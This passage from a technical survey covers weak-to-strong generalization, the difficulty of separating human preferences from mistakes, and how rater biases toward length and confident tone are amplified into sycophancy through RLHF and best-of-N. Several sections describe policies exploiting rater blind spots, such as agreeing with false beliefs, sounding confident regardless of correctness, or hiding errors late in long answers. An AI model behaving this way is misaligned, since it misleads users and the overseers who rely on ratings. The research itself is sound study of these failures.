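Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify several ways a student can outperform its supervisor. If the supervisor has fitted noise in its training data, a student with a stronger preference for simple solutions will smooth some of it out. A student can also learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor can't capture. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that the gains can be large in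 simple two-layer networks. Under some conditions, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error would cut the student's to a quarter. Other targets and stopping times gave smaller improvements or none in the same networks.

Theoretical work has also found a decline similar to the one Burns and colleagues saw during training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a small image-style network learning from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could then make the student worse.

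*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, a student can filter out much of the random variation in its supervisor's labels. But if the supervisor can't represent some part of the truth, that limits how well the student can perform, even when the student could have learned that part from better labels.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study a strong model that has the relevant skills but applies them in the wrong proportions, and a supervisor that shows the right proportions imperfectly. The strong model's own data and the supervisor's labels are biased in different ways. Combining the two, or having the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them, leaves an error that more data cannot remove. They describe an idealized procedure that would remove the error, but it may not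 be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

A supervisor can also be biased because its training data was unrepresentative. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak supervisor mixes up the animal and the background more than a strong student does. Let a be the share of unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, in the supervisor's training data, and b their share among the items it labels for the student. If a = b, the student always beats the supervisor given enough labels. If they differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (b − a)² grows. For a supervisor trained with 5% unusual cases, (b − a)² is 16 times as large when it labels data with 25% of them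 as when it labels data with 10%, so the student would tend to gain much less.

The paper finds this pattern both in theory and in experiments on real image datasets. Something similar could happen with human raters who learned to judge answers from ordinary writing, where confidence may be a fair guide to knowledge, and now judge models that sound confident about everything. This is an extrapolation, because the supervisors in the paper were models.

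### Students and supervisors with the same blind spots

A student can correct its supervisor's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study.

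They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most items whatever their mistakes. Their measure compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of two-way questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

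Student models gained more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they resembled their supervisor less. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Most of the raw correlation may therefore reflect how much room there was to improve. The remaining correlation is statistically clear, but the study can't show that similarity causes the smaller gains.

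In the same study, when the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. So students avoided most of the supervisor errors they were capable of avoiding, but still got more than a quarter of these items wrong. When the supervisor was right but the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. So students also learned some things from their supervisors that they didn't learn from correct labels alone.

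Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Companies increasingly use models as raters, so a strong student's own knowledge could protect it less against its rater's errors. It isn't clear how far models' mistakes also resemble people's. The paper cites an earlier finding that image models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If that holds for language models and human raters, a strong student's knowledge could also protect it less against human errors.

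### Predicting which labels to trust

A developer who can predict a supervisor's errors can also discard the labels that are likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether a weak supervisor's answer was correct, using the supervisor's internal activations as it finished answering. They trained the network on questions with known answers and applied it to other datasets in the same format. The student models then trained only on the labels it scored highest.

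On five multiple-choice benchmarks, this nearly matched training on correct labels. The table gives average accuracy for the largest student in each of two model families:

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | No training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

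Filtered labels did about as well as correct ones for five of the eight students, significantly better for one and significantly worse for two. The filter also helped with mathematics and chess, but it was less reliable when the researchers moved it from one format to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

In weak-to-strong experiments, high scores on the original measure can reflect what the student could do before training as well as what it learned from flawed labels. On the OLMo2 benchmarks, the student trained on unfiltered labels recovers 83% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, but it would have recovered 81% without any training because it was already much better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the student's own starting point. On that basis, training on unfiltered labels recovered only 12% of the possible gain, while training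 on filtered labels recovered 96%.

The filter is good evidence that a learner can exploit predictable errors if someone has correct answers to a related set of questions. Applying it to human raters would be harder because their internal activations aren't available, so the filter would have to rely on the item, the rater's record or the time spent. Raters also judge many things that have no answer key.

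### Small models' errors and people's errors

The most encouraging result above, that larger students copy fewer errors, comes from experiments with small language models as supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold for human supervisors. Large models train on huge amounts of human writing, and future ones will likely be very good at predicting what people think and say. The students in these experiments had no similar practice predicting small models during pretraining, so they may have avoided copying errors more easily than future models will with human supervisors.

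*Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that a predictor needs a good model of human behavior to forecast a world with people in it, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model, so the human simulator would require little extra. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, shows that a pretrained model can learn to predict human choices better than specialized theories do, though it was trained on millions of choices.

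Burns and colleagues also worry that pretraining may have shown the students many of the right answers, since people discuss such questions online. A future model more capable than people might have no such examples to draw on. To test this, they took image models pretrained without labels and trained classifiers on their features, using labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The best student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. Students can therefore avoid some of their supervisor's errors without having seen the answers, although this one closed less than half of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own with correct labels.

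How easily a model acquires an error can depend on whether it already makes that error. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models to end an eight-item list one item early about 20% of the time, then trained student models that almost never did this. The teachers were larger than the students, so this isn't weak-to-strong training, but it isolates how an error spreads.

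The researchers compared two training objectives. One pushed the student toward the words the teacher would have chosen at each point. The other had the teacher grade the words that the student itself had chosen. If the student makes the error with probability p and the teacher with probability q, then in a simplified model the student's log-odds of making the error change at these rates:

toward the teacher's choices: proportional to q − p

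grading the student's choices: proportional to p(1 − p) · (logit q − logit p)

Here logit means log-odds. With q = 20% and p = 0.07%, the first rate is about 50 times the second, because a student that almost never makes the error gives the teacher almost no examples of it to grade. The experiments also found a difference in this direction. Within 42 training steps, pushing the student toward the teacher's choices raised its error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points on average, while grading the student's choices raised it by less than 0.05 points.

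The protection was fragile. In one pair of models, a student that made the error on just 0.11% of its outputs before grading came to make it at least half as often as the teacher. With five times as much training, three of eight runs acquired the error even though the student started without it. Li and colleagues planted these errors, and their results cover only single decisions in structured outputs. But a model pretrained on human text probably already makes many common human errors some of the time, such as overconfident claims and popular misconceptions. Grading would probably spread those errors fastest.

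Experiments with real human mistakes give mixed support to the worry. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10N repeated raters' mistakes on new images, but they had little prior knowledge with which to correct those mistakes. Zhu and Kang's database experiment is more relevant because it included very large pretrained models. Even these lost accuracy when trained on people's mistakes, though this doesn't show that they copied them. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which third graders would supervise a strong model to see whether it treats their errors the way it treats a small model's.

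## Can a better model of human behavior separate preferences from mistakes?

A developer who could predict every choice a rater will make would still need a way to tell which choices are mistakes. In a 2015 essay, Christiano describes an idealized version of the task of separating preferences from mistakes. Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out all the practical difficulties of collecting data and fitting models, but he considers even this version wide open.

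Better predictions of human choices bring us closer to a full table of what a person would do in each situation, but a system that follows the table only imitates the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a model of their mistakes to work out which actions to keep and which to change. In RLHF, the reward model imitates the rater's judgment rather than their writing, so the policy can write better answers than the rater could. But a reward model that predicts the rater's choices perfectly still gives a high score to a confident wrong answer that the rater would have picked.

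Training a model only to predict choices accurately doesn't reveal which choices are mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would push its accuracy below 99%, making the model that is wrong about the person's values look better.

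In another example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last one. A model that treats her as rational apart from random noise becomes very confident after six days that the paper matters less to her than avoiding the work. When she finishes it after all, the model attributes everything she did to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

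Simple models of error can be good enough in narrow domains. Christiano thinks they can work for driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Different preferences behind the same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot narrow down what a person wants. The paper models a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains any biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior.

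Suppose a rater compares a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one and picks the confident one. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of the confident answer | Value of the hesitant answer | How the rater decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the answer with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the answer with the lower value |
| Indifferent rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Picks the confident answer, whatever the values |
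| Misled by tone | 0 | 1 | Picks the answer with the higher value unless the other sounds more confident |

A system that tried to give this rater what they value would write confident wrong answers if the rater is rational, and hesitant correct answers if the rater is anti-rational or misled. If the rater is indifferent, neither kind of answer would be better by the rater's values.

Recording more choices doesn't help us separate preferences from mistakes, because we can explain any record in several ways. We can call the person rational by giving a value of 1 to whatever they did and 0 to everything else, anti-rational by changing the 1 to -1, or indifferent by treating the whole record as a rule they follow.

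The Bradley–Terry model excludes the anti-rational explanation by assuming that β is positive. In the Linda problem, changing β from 1 to −1 gives the right answer the 1.4-point lead that the wrong answer had. Both versions predict the same choices, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to separate preferences from mistakes. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations all come close to this minimum because a few extra lines of code can build them from the behavior. Reversing the sign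 of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. They argue that similar problems arise if we also count the program's running time.

The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the others is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

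These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but so is human behavior. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behavior may already contain something like the sensible explanation, and the other three would be slightly longer. But the sign-reversed version would be nearly as short, and the choice of programming language could decide which of the two is shorter.

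### How far the impossibility result reaches

The result shows that inferring preferences takes some assumption beyond simplicity, but not that reasonable assumptions are hard to find. People constantly judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and hope that a small set of these would let a system infer the rest from data.

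For a factual question, we can reasonably assume that the rater wants the right answer. That assumption excludes the rational and indifferent explanations in the table, and it lets data separate the remaining two, anti-rational and misled. When the right answer is also the confident one, only a misled rater picks it.

Many other questions have no such obvious assumption. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A capable language model has presumably learned from text how people usually judge one another's mistakes, and this could supply many of the missing assumptions. But developers would still have to decide whether to rely on those judgments, which are themselves biased.

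Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win. If she called because her cards were probably better, she seems to want the money. If she ignored her cards and called because his confidence suggested he would win, she seems to want to flatter him. Interpreting a person's reasoning this way also requires assumptions, in this case about what the steps mean.

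Even if we know exactly how someone makes decisions, their reward can remain uncertain when actions have later consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the behavior perfectly. This estimate mixes an action's immediate reward with the value of what it leads to, so it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Observing people in several environments can reduce this uncertainty, and some predictions about new environments are reliable even when the reward is only partly known.

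### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner from behavior. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of simulated people: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, prone to temptation they foresaw, and prone to temptation they didn't foresee. Each type came in a version with random noise and one without.

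The main assumption was that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This can't rule out the anti-rational explanation, so the researchers added one of two assumptions. In one version, they knew the person's reward function in 7,000 tasks, trained the network on those, and inferred the reward in 1,000 others. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

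To score each method, they found the best plan for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

| Model of the person | Share of the maximum reward, average of 12 simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

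The network with neither aid predicted behavior best, even though it recovered almost nothing about the rewards, which represent what each simulated person wants. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner. The gap was similar for most of the other simulated people. The first network's planner and rewards reproduced the behavior together, but the rewards meant little on their own.

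Learning the planner also reduced the reward, because the network planned only approximately. For the optimal person, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. This loss of about 11 points is slightly larger than the 7 to 10 points gained, on average, by learning the planner instead of assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues conclude that the best approach, at least for now, combines learning with knowledge of human biases.

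Newer networks may plan much better, but they would still need assumptions, such as that people make the same kinds of mistakes in different tasks. That assumption may be false, so a system that learned how raters err on questions with known answers could misjudge their errors on harder questions without known answers.

### Known biases and a fitted β

A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer if researchers know what the bias is. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a simulated driver merging into traffic, who has one of four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so an observer learns almost nothing about which one the driver has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead sometimes overtakes by going off the road, but only when speed matters a lot to them. An observer who knows that this driver plans only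 three steps ahead gains about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward function.

In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested, each at its best setting, were more informative about a person's reward function than perfect rationality. These results assume that the observer has a correct model of the bias and a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. If the observer instead treats a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its estimate of the reward function can be worse than if it had ignored the behavior.

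*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* needs much less knowledge about the person, because it estimates only β. The researchers give people a known goal, estimate β from how reliably they pursue it, and use that β to infer their other goals. They tested this in simulations with four known goals and five responses for each. When people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, the method worked better than setting β to 1, though it still often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. It didn't help with optimistic people. For them, the best β varied from goal to goal, and when the optimism was strong, no Boltzmann model fitted their behavior well.

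The paper also explains why setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose a rater picks a response that is truly 2 points worse. Under the true rewards, the probability of this choice is 27% if β is 0.5, but only 2% if β is 2. A learner that uses the higher value is therefore much quicker to reject the true rewards because of one mistake.

In a test with seven people, fitting β helped when they had to demonstrate a task with awkward controls. It made little difference when they compared options, because they were almost always right. The method assumes that people adopt the goal they are given and pursue it about as reliably as their own goals.

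On questions like the Linda problem, the best nonnegative β is 0, which discards the answers even though they should be reversed. Newer methods are more flexible because they adjust β for each label.

### When small errors in the model matter

Even a good model of a person will be slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues constructed a small but very damaging bias that changes the probabilities of exactly the actions that end up in the data.

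They consider this unlikely in practice. Their more encouraging result applies to people who respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL(actual behavior ‖ assumed behavior)

Here c measures how sharply the data favor one reward over others. If behavior barely depends on the reward, as with the driver who planned seven steps ahead, c is small and the bound guarantees little. The bound is on the squared error, so cutting the KL divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the error itself.

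Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers used a model closer to how people played, they inferred the location of the pad more accurately.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the bound assumes that the right model of the person, together with the data, leaves only one possible reward. The bound also compares actual and assumed behavior under the true reward, so checking that the KL divergence is small requires knowing what the person wants. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew this because they had placed the landing pad. The bound gives no guarantee for a model that matches behavior perfectly under a wrong reward.

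Other papers have studied the same question with different standards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given limit. Less encouragingly, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of models isn't robust to a wrong discount factor, which measures how much a person values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

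The results of Hong and colleagues also suggest that assuming the wrong discount factor matters most when people plan far ahead. Their upper bound on the difference in behavior is over 1,000 times as large when the assumed and true discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 as when they are 0.50 and 0.49, although the actual difference may be far below the bound. Choosing between two finished responses usually involves little planning, so a wrong discount factor is probably a bigger problem when a system infers goals from long sequences of actions.

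### Testing people under changed conditions

Another way to identify a bias is to change what people experience and see how they react. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied users who repeatedly choose among several options and learn from the results how often each one succeeds. Suppose two options succeed 50% and 75% of the time, but a user fails to notice 20% of successes. To an observer who sees only the choices, this user looks exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40% and 60% of the time. In simulations of such fixed biases, classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the biased users from their choices.

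Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can interfere with outcomes. A user with this bias tends to overlook failures of an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to distinguish most biased users from unbiased ones.

Biechy and colleagues say this would be far too disruptive for real users, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. The test also can't distinguish the user who overlooks 20% of successes from the matching unbiased user, because forced failures affect both the same way.

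Experiments of this kind still require assumptions. The complete table in the easy goal inference problem includes how the person would react to every possible experiment, yet many sets of preferences fit it. Researchers can identify confirmation bias from forced failures only because they assume that users want their choices to succeed.

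## How does a rating error become something a policy is trained to produce?

Developers train a policy on the reward model's scores rather than on the raters' choices themselves. A rating error can therefore shape the policy only if it changes those scores in a way the policy can act on. That takes three conditions:

- The reward model can predict the error from what it sees, which is usually just the prompt and the response.
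- The error doesn't cancel out when the developer pools the raters.
- The policy controls the feature that triggers the error.

Control matters because the standard objective compares different responses to the same prompt. If a confusing prompt leads raters to overrate every response to it by the same amount, the rescaling step removes the error before it can affect the policy.

| Source of error | Can the reward model see it? | Do raters lean the same way? | Can the policy control it? |
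|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Confident tone | Yes, if it can represent tone | Probably | Yes |
| Presentation order | Not if it scores each response separately | Partly | No |
| Fatigue at certain hours | No | Possibly | No |
| Skimming of long answers | Yes, through length | Probably | Yes |

### Length, tone, order and fatigue

Length meets all three conditions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes in a French arena where people compare chatbot answers. Length was associated with about 8% higher odds of winning, and each standard deviation of extra bold text with about 17% higher odds. Some of the length effect may not be rating error, since longer answers can be more complete.

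*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured how such preferences affect a policy. It trained models with direct preference optimization on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 real raters who tended to favor longer answers and Markdown formatting. Training lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (word pieces) in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 in one with 8 billion.

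The raters favored formatting about as strongly as length, but the share of formatted answers barely changed. In the smaller model it rose from 58% to 62%, within the variation between training runs. So the three conditions make amplification possible but don't determine its size. The change may have been small partly because Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the share for length, which excluded formatting that simply came with longer answers.

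They also proved that a policy can absorb only the part of a bias that raters share, because the policy never learns who is rating. To test this, they simulated 60 raters who favored responses signed with certain names. When the raters mostly agreed on which names to favor, training raised the share of responses with those names from 50% to 96%. Disagreement among raters protects the policy only if the opposing sides nearly balance. When a group of 20 raters leaned the other way on a second feature of the names, their votes cancelled only part of the bias, and training still raised the favored share from 52% to 99%.

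A confident tone is also easy for a policy to produce. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) simulates raters who like confidence by giving a small bonus for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". A policy can add these words without having any more information about the question.

A policy can't exploit presentation order. Even if a reward model read both responses together and learned to favor the second one, the policy couldn't choose where its response appears.

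The effect of fatigue depends on what triggers the mistakes. If raters do worse late in the afternoon, the policy can't benefit, because it has no information about or control over when someone will rate its responses. But suppose raters get tired of long answers and skim the last third. The reward model can then learn to penalize mistakes near the end of a long answer only slightly, and the policy can write long answers with mistakes near the end.

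Fatigue at random times can matter too, if tired raters rely more on some feature of the response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's untested hypothesis about strained raters is an example. In the earlier example, strain raised the overall rate of choosing the comforting response from 50% to 53%. They calculate that a reward model fitted to these choices would give that response about 0.12 extra points. If half of a policy's responses were comforting at the start, this bonus would raise the share to 56% at λ = 2 and to 77% at λ = 10, both larger shifts than the 3 percentage points in the labels.

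### What a better reward model learns about tone

A worked example shows how the same labels can look like noise to one reward model and contain a usable pattern for another. Suppose raters choose between responses A and B like this:

P(A over B) = logistic(2Δq + 1Δc)

Here Δq is how much better A is than B. Δc is +1 if A sounds confident and B hesitant, and −1 for the reverse. If A is better by one point in every pair and sounds confident in half of them, raters choose A 95% of the time when it sounds confident and 73% of the time when it sounds hesitant, or 84% overall.

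A reward model that can't represent tone can fit only the 84%. The quality weight that best fits this figure is ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. This is below the true weight of 2, so the model overestimates how noisy the raters are. A reward model that can represent tone can fit both percentages and recovers the true weights of 2 for quality and 1 for tone.

Suppose developers train a policy on each reward model. At the start, half of each policy's responses are good (one point better than the rest) and half are confident, with confidence independent of quality.

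| | Reward model blind to tone | Reward model that sees tone |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality | 1.67 | 2 |
| Weight on confident tone | None | 1 |
| Raters' choices predicted correctly | 84% | 84% |
| Good responses after training at λ = 2 | 97% | 98% |
| Confident responses after training at λ = 2 | 50% | 88% |

The better reward model improves quality slightly but changes tone a lot. Under the e^(λr) formula with λ = 2, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a confident response by e², or about 7.4. If the odds start even, they become 7.4 to 1, which gives the 88% probability.

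Measuring accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, wouldn't reveal the difference. Both models always predict that raters will choose the better response, so both are right 84% of the time. The model with access to tone is only better at estimating how likely each choice is, with an average loss of 0.56 bits per label compared with 0.63 for the other model.

### When raters can't judge the quality

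On some items, raters can't tell which response is better. In the example, their choices then depend only on tone:

P(A over B) = logistic(1Δc)

Raters choose the confident response 73% of the time, although it is the better one only half of the time. A reward model that cannot detect tone finds no pattern in these choices, so training on its scores leaves the policy unchanged. A reward model that can detect tone gives it a weight of 1 and quality a weight of 0. Training on that model's scores at λ = 2 again raises the share of confident responses to 88%, but the share of good ones stays at 50%.

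Real datasets mix items that raters can judge with items they can't. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and two reward models can both detect quality and tone, but only one can distinguish the items raters could judge from those they couldn't. The model that can't has to use the same weights everywhere, and its best fit is about 0.84 for both quality and tone. The other learns separate weights for each kind of item.

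| After training at λ = 2 | Same weights everywhere | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses, items raters can judge | 84% | 98% |
| Good responses, items raters can't judge | 84% | 50% |
| Confident responses, all items | 84% | 88% |

The less capable reward model does better on the hard items because it applies what it learned from the easy ones. The more capable one has learned that raters don't reward quality on the hard items. It behaves like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which answers as a person would even when it could give a more accurate answer. The comparison assumes that the reward model can recognize quality where the raters can't, which won't always be true.

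Some evidence suggests that raters rely more on surface features when content is hard to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that ratings depended more on response length when prompts were longer and when the topic was controversial. On controversial topics, ratings also depended less on whether the response was relevant to the prompt.

Experts may rely on such features too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare AI-written legal work of deliberately different quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. In a follow-up, they had the AI model rewrite the worse document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

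If the new version differed only in length, these figures imply a weight of about 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length. But Yang and colleagues caution that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so part of the 0.56 could reflect quality.

Relying on tone can be reasonable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' answers were wrong 64% of the time when they contained a hedge and 40% of the time when they didn't. If only one of two answers is hedged and exactly one is right, the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time, assuming their errors are otherwise unrelated. That happens to match a rater with a tone weight of 1. The real figure may be lower for two answers to the same question, because models may hedge more on harder questions. Tone is useful to a rater only while it varies with correctness. Once a policy sounds confident about everything,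 its tone no longer helps raters identify correct answers, but a reward model trained on the older comparisons will keep rewarding confidence.

### The covariance theorem

A model can still exploit a bias that cancels out across raters if the prompt shows which way each rater leans. Suppose half of the raters support a policy proposal, half oppose it, and each prefers responses that share their view, so neither position is favored overall. If the prompts reveal the raters' views, a reward model can learn that agreeing with the view in the prompt earns approval. Models' tendency to affirm a user's beliefs, even false ones, is called sycophancy.

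Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes this behavior more common. Let g be any measurable feature of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user's false belief. For the ideal policy under the standard objective, they prove that:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(λr)) / average of e^(λr)

Here r is the reward, and the covariance and the average on the right are taken over the starting policy's responses to one prompt. (The paper writes β for λ.) Training increases a behavior exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with e^(λr) among the responses the starting policy could already produce.

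For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, the formula becomes:

change in the share of agreeing responses = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average of e^(λr)

Here p is the share of agreeing responses before training, m₁ is the average of e^(λr) among them, and m₀ is the same average among responses that correct the user. The same formula gives the rise in confident tone from 50% to 88% in the worked example.

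When the optimization pressure is low, only the average rewards matter:

change in the share ≈ λ · p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

A little optimization increases sycophancy if agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. This is the mean-gap condition. Across many prompts, the overall change in sycophancy is the average of the changes on each prompt, so a gap on some prompts can offset the opposite gap on others.

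Under stronger optimization, rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose half of the starting policy's responses agree, and each earns 1 point. Of the correcting responses, 19 in 20 earn 0 points and the remaining one earns 3. Agreement has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.15, and at λ = 1 its share rises from 50% to 58%. At λ = 2 its share is only 26%, because the corrections that earn 3 points now make up most of the responses. The reversal can instead favor agreement if the rare, very high rewards go to agreeing responses. The gap in mean reward before training is therefore not enough to predict which responses heavy optimization will favor.

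### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this method, called best-of-N:

change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one, so a response at the 90th percentile has U = 0.9. Raising U to a high power leaves substantial weight only on responses near the top. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap, because best-of-N uses only the ranking.

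In the example with rare excellent corrections, best-of-4 raises the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 85%, because a sample of four usually contains an agreeing response and no excellent correction. A sample of 64 usually does contain an excellent correction, so the share falls to 20%. With the same reward model, best-of-N can make a behavior much more common when N is small and much rarer when N is large.

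### A policy that is already sure

The factor p(1 − p) limits these effects when a policy almost always corrects a particular false belief, because p is then close to zero and training has little variation to amplify. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same factor protected students that almost never made their teachers' error. More knowledgeable policies may therefore be safer on factual questions, even when the reward model favors agreement.

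The protection has limits, since training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ whatever the starting share. If agreement earns exactly one extra point and a policy starts out agreeing 0.1% of the time, the formula gives a share of only 0.7% after training at λ = 2, but 96% at λ = 10. In practice, a policy might never sample such a rare response often enough to learn this. The protection is weaker on questions of taste or politics, where the policy may not strongly favor one answer before training.

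### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues next ask which patterns in raters' choices produce a positive mean reward gap. Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response, can show how raters value agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over the mixed pairs.

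A reward model can give agreement a lower average score than correction even when agreement wins most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of its comparisons with corrections. But its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so its average score is slightly lower.

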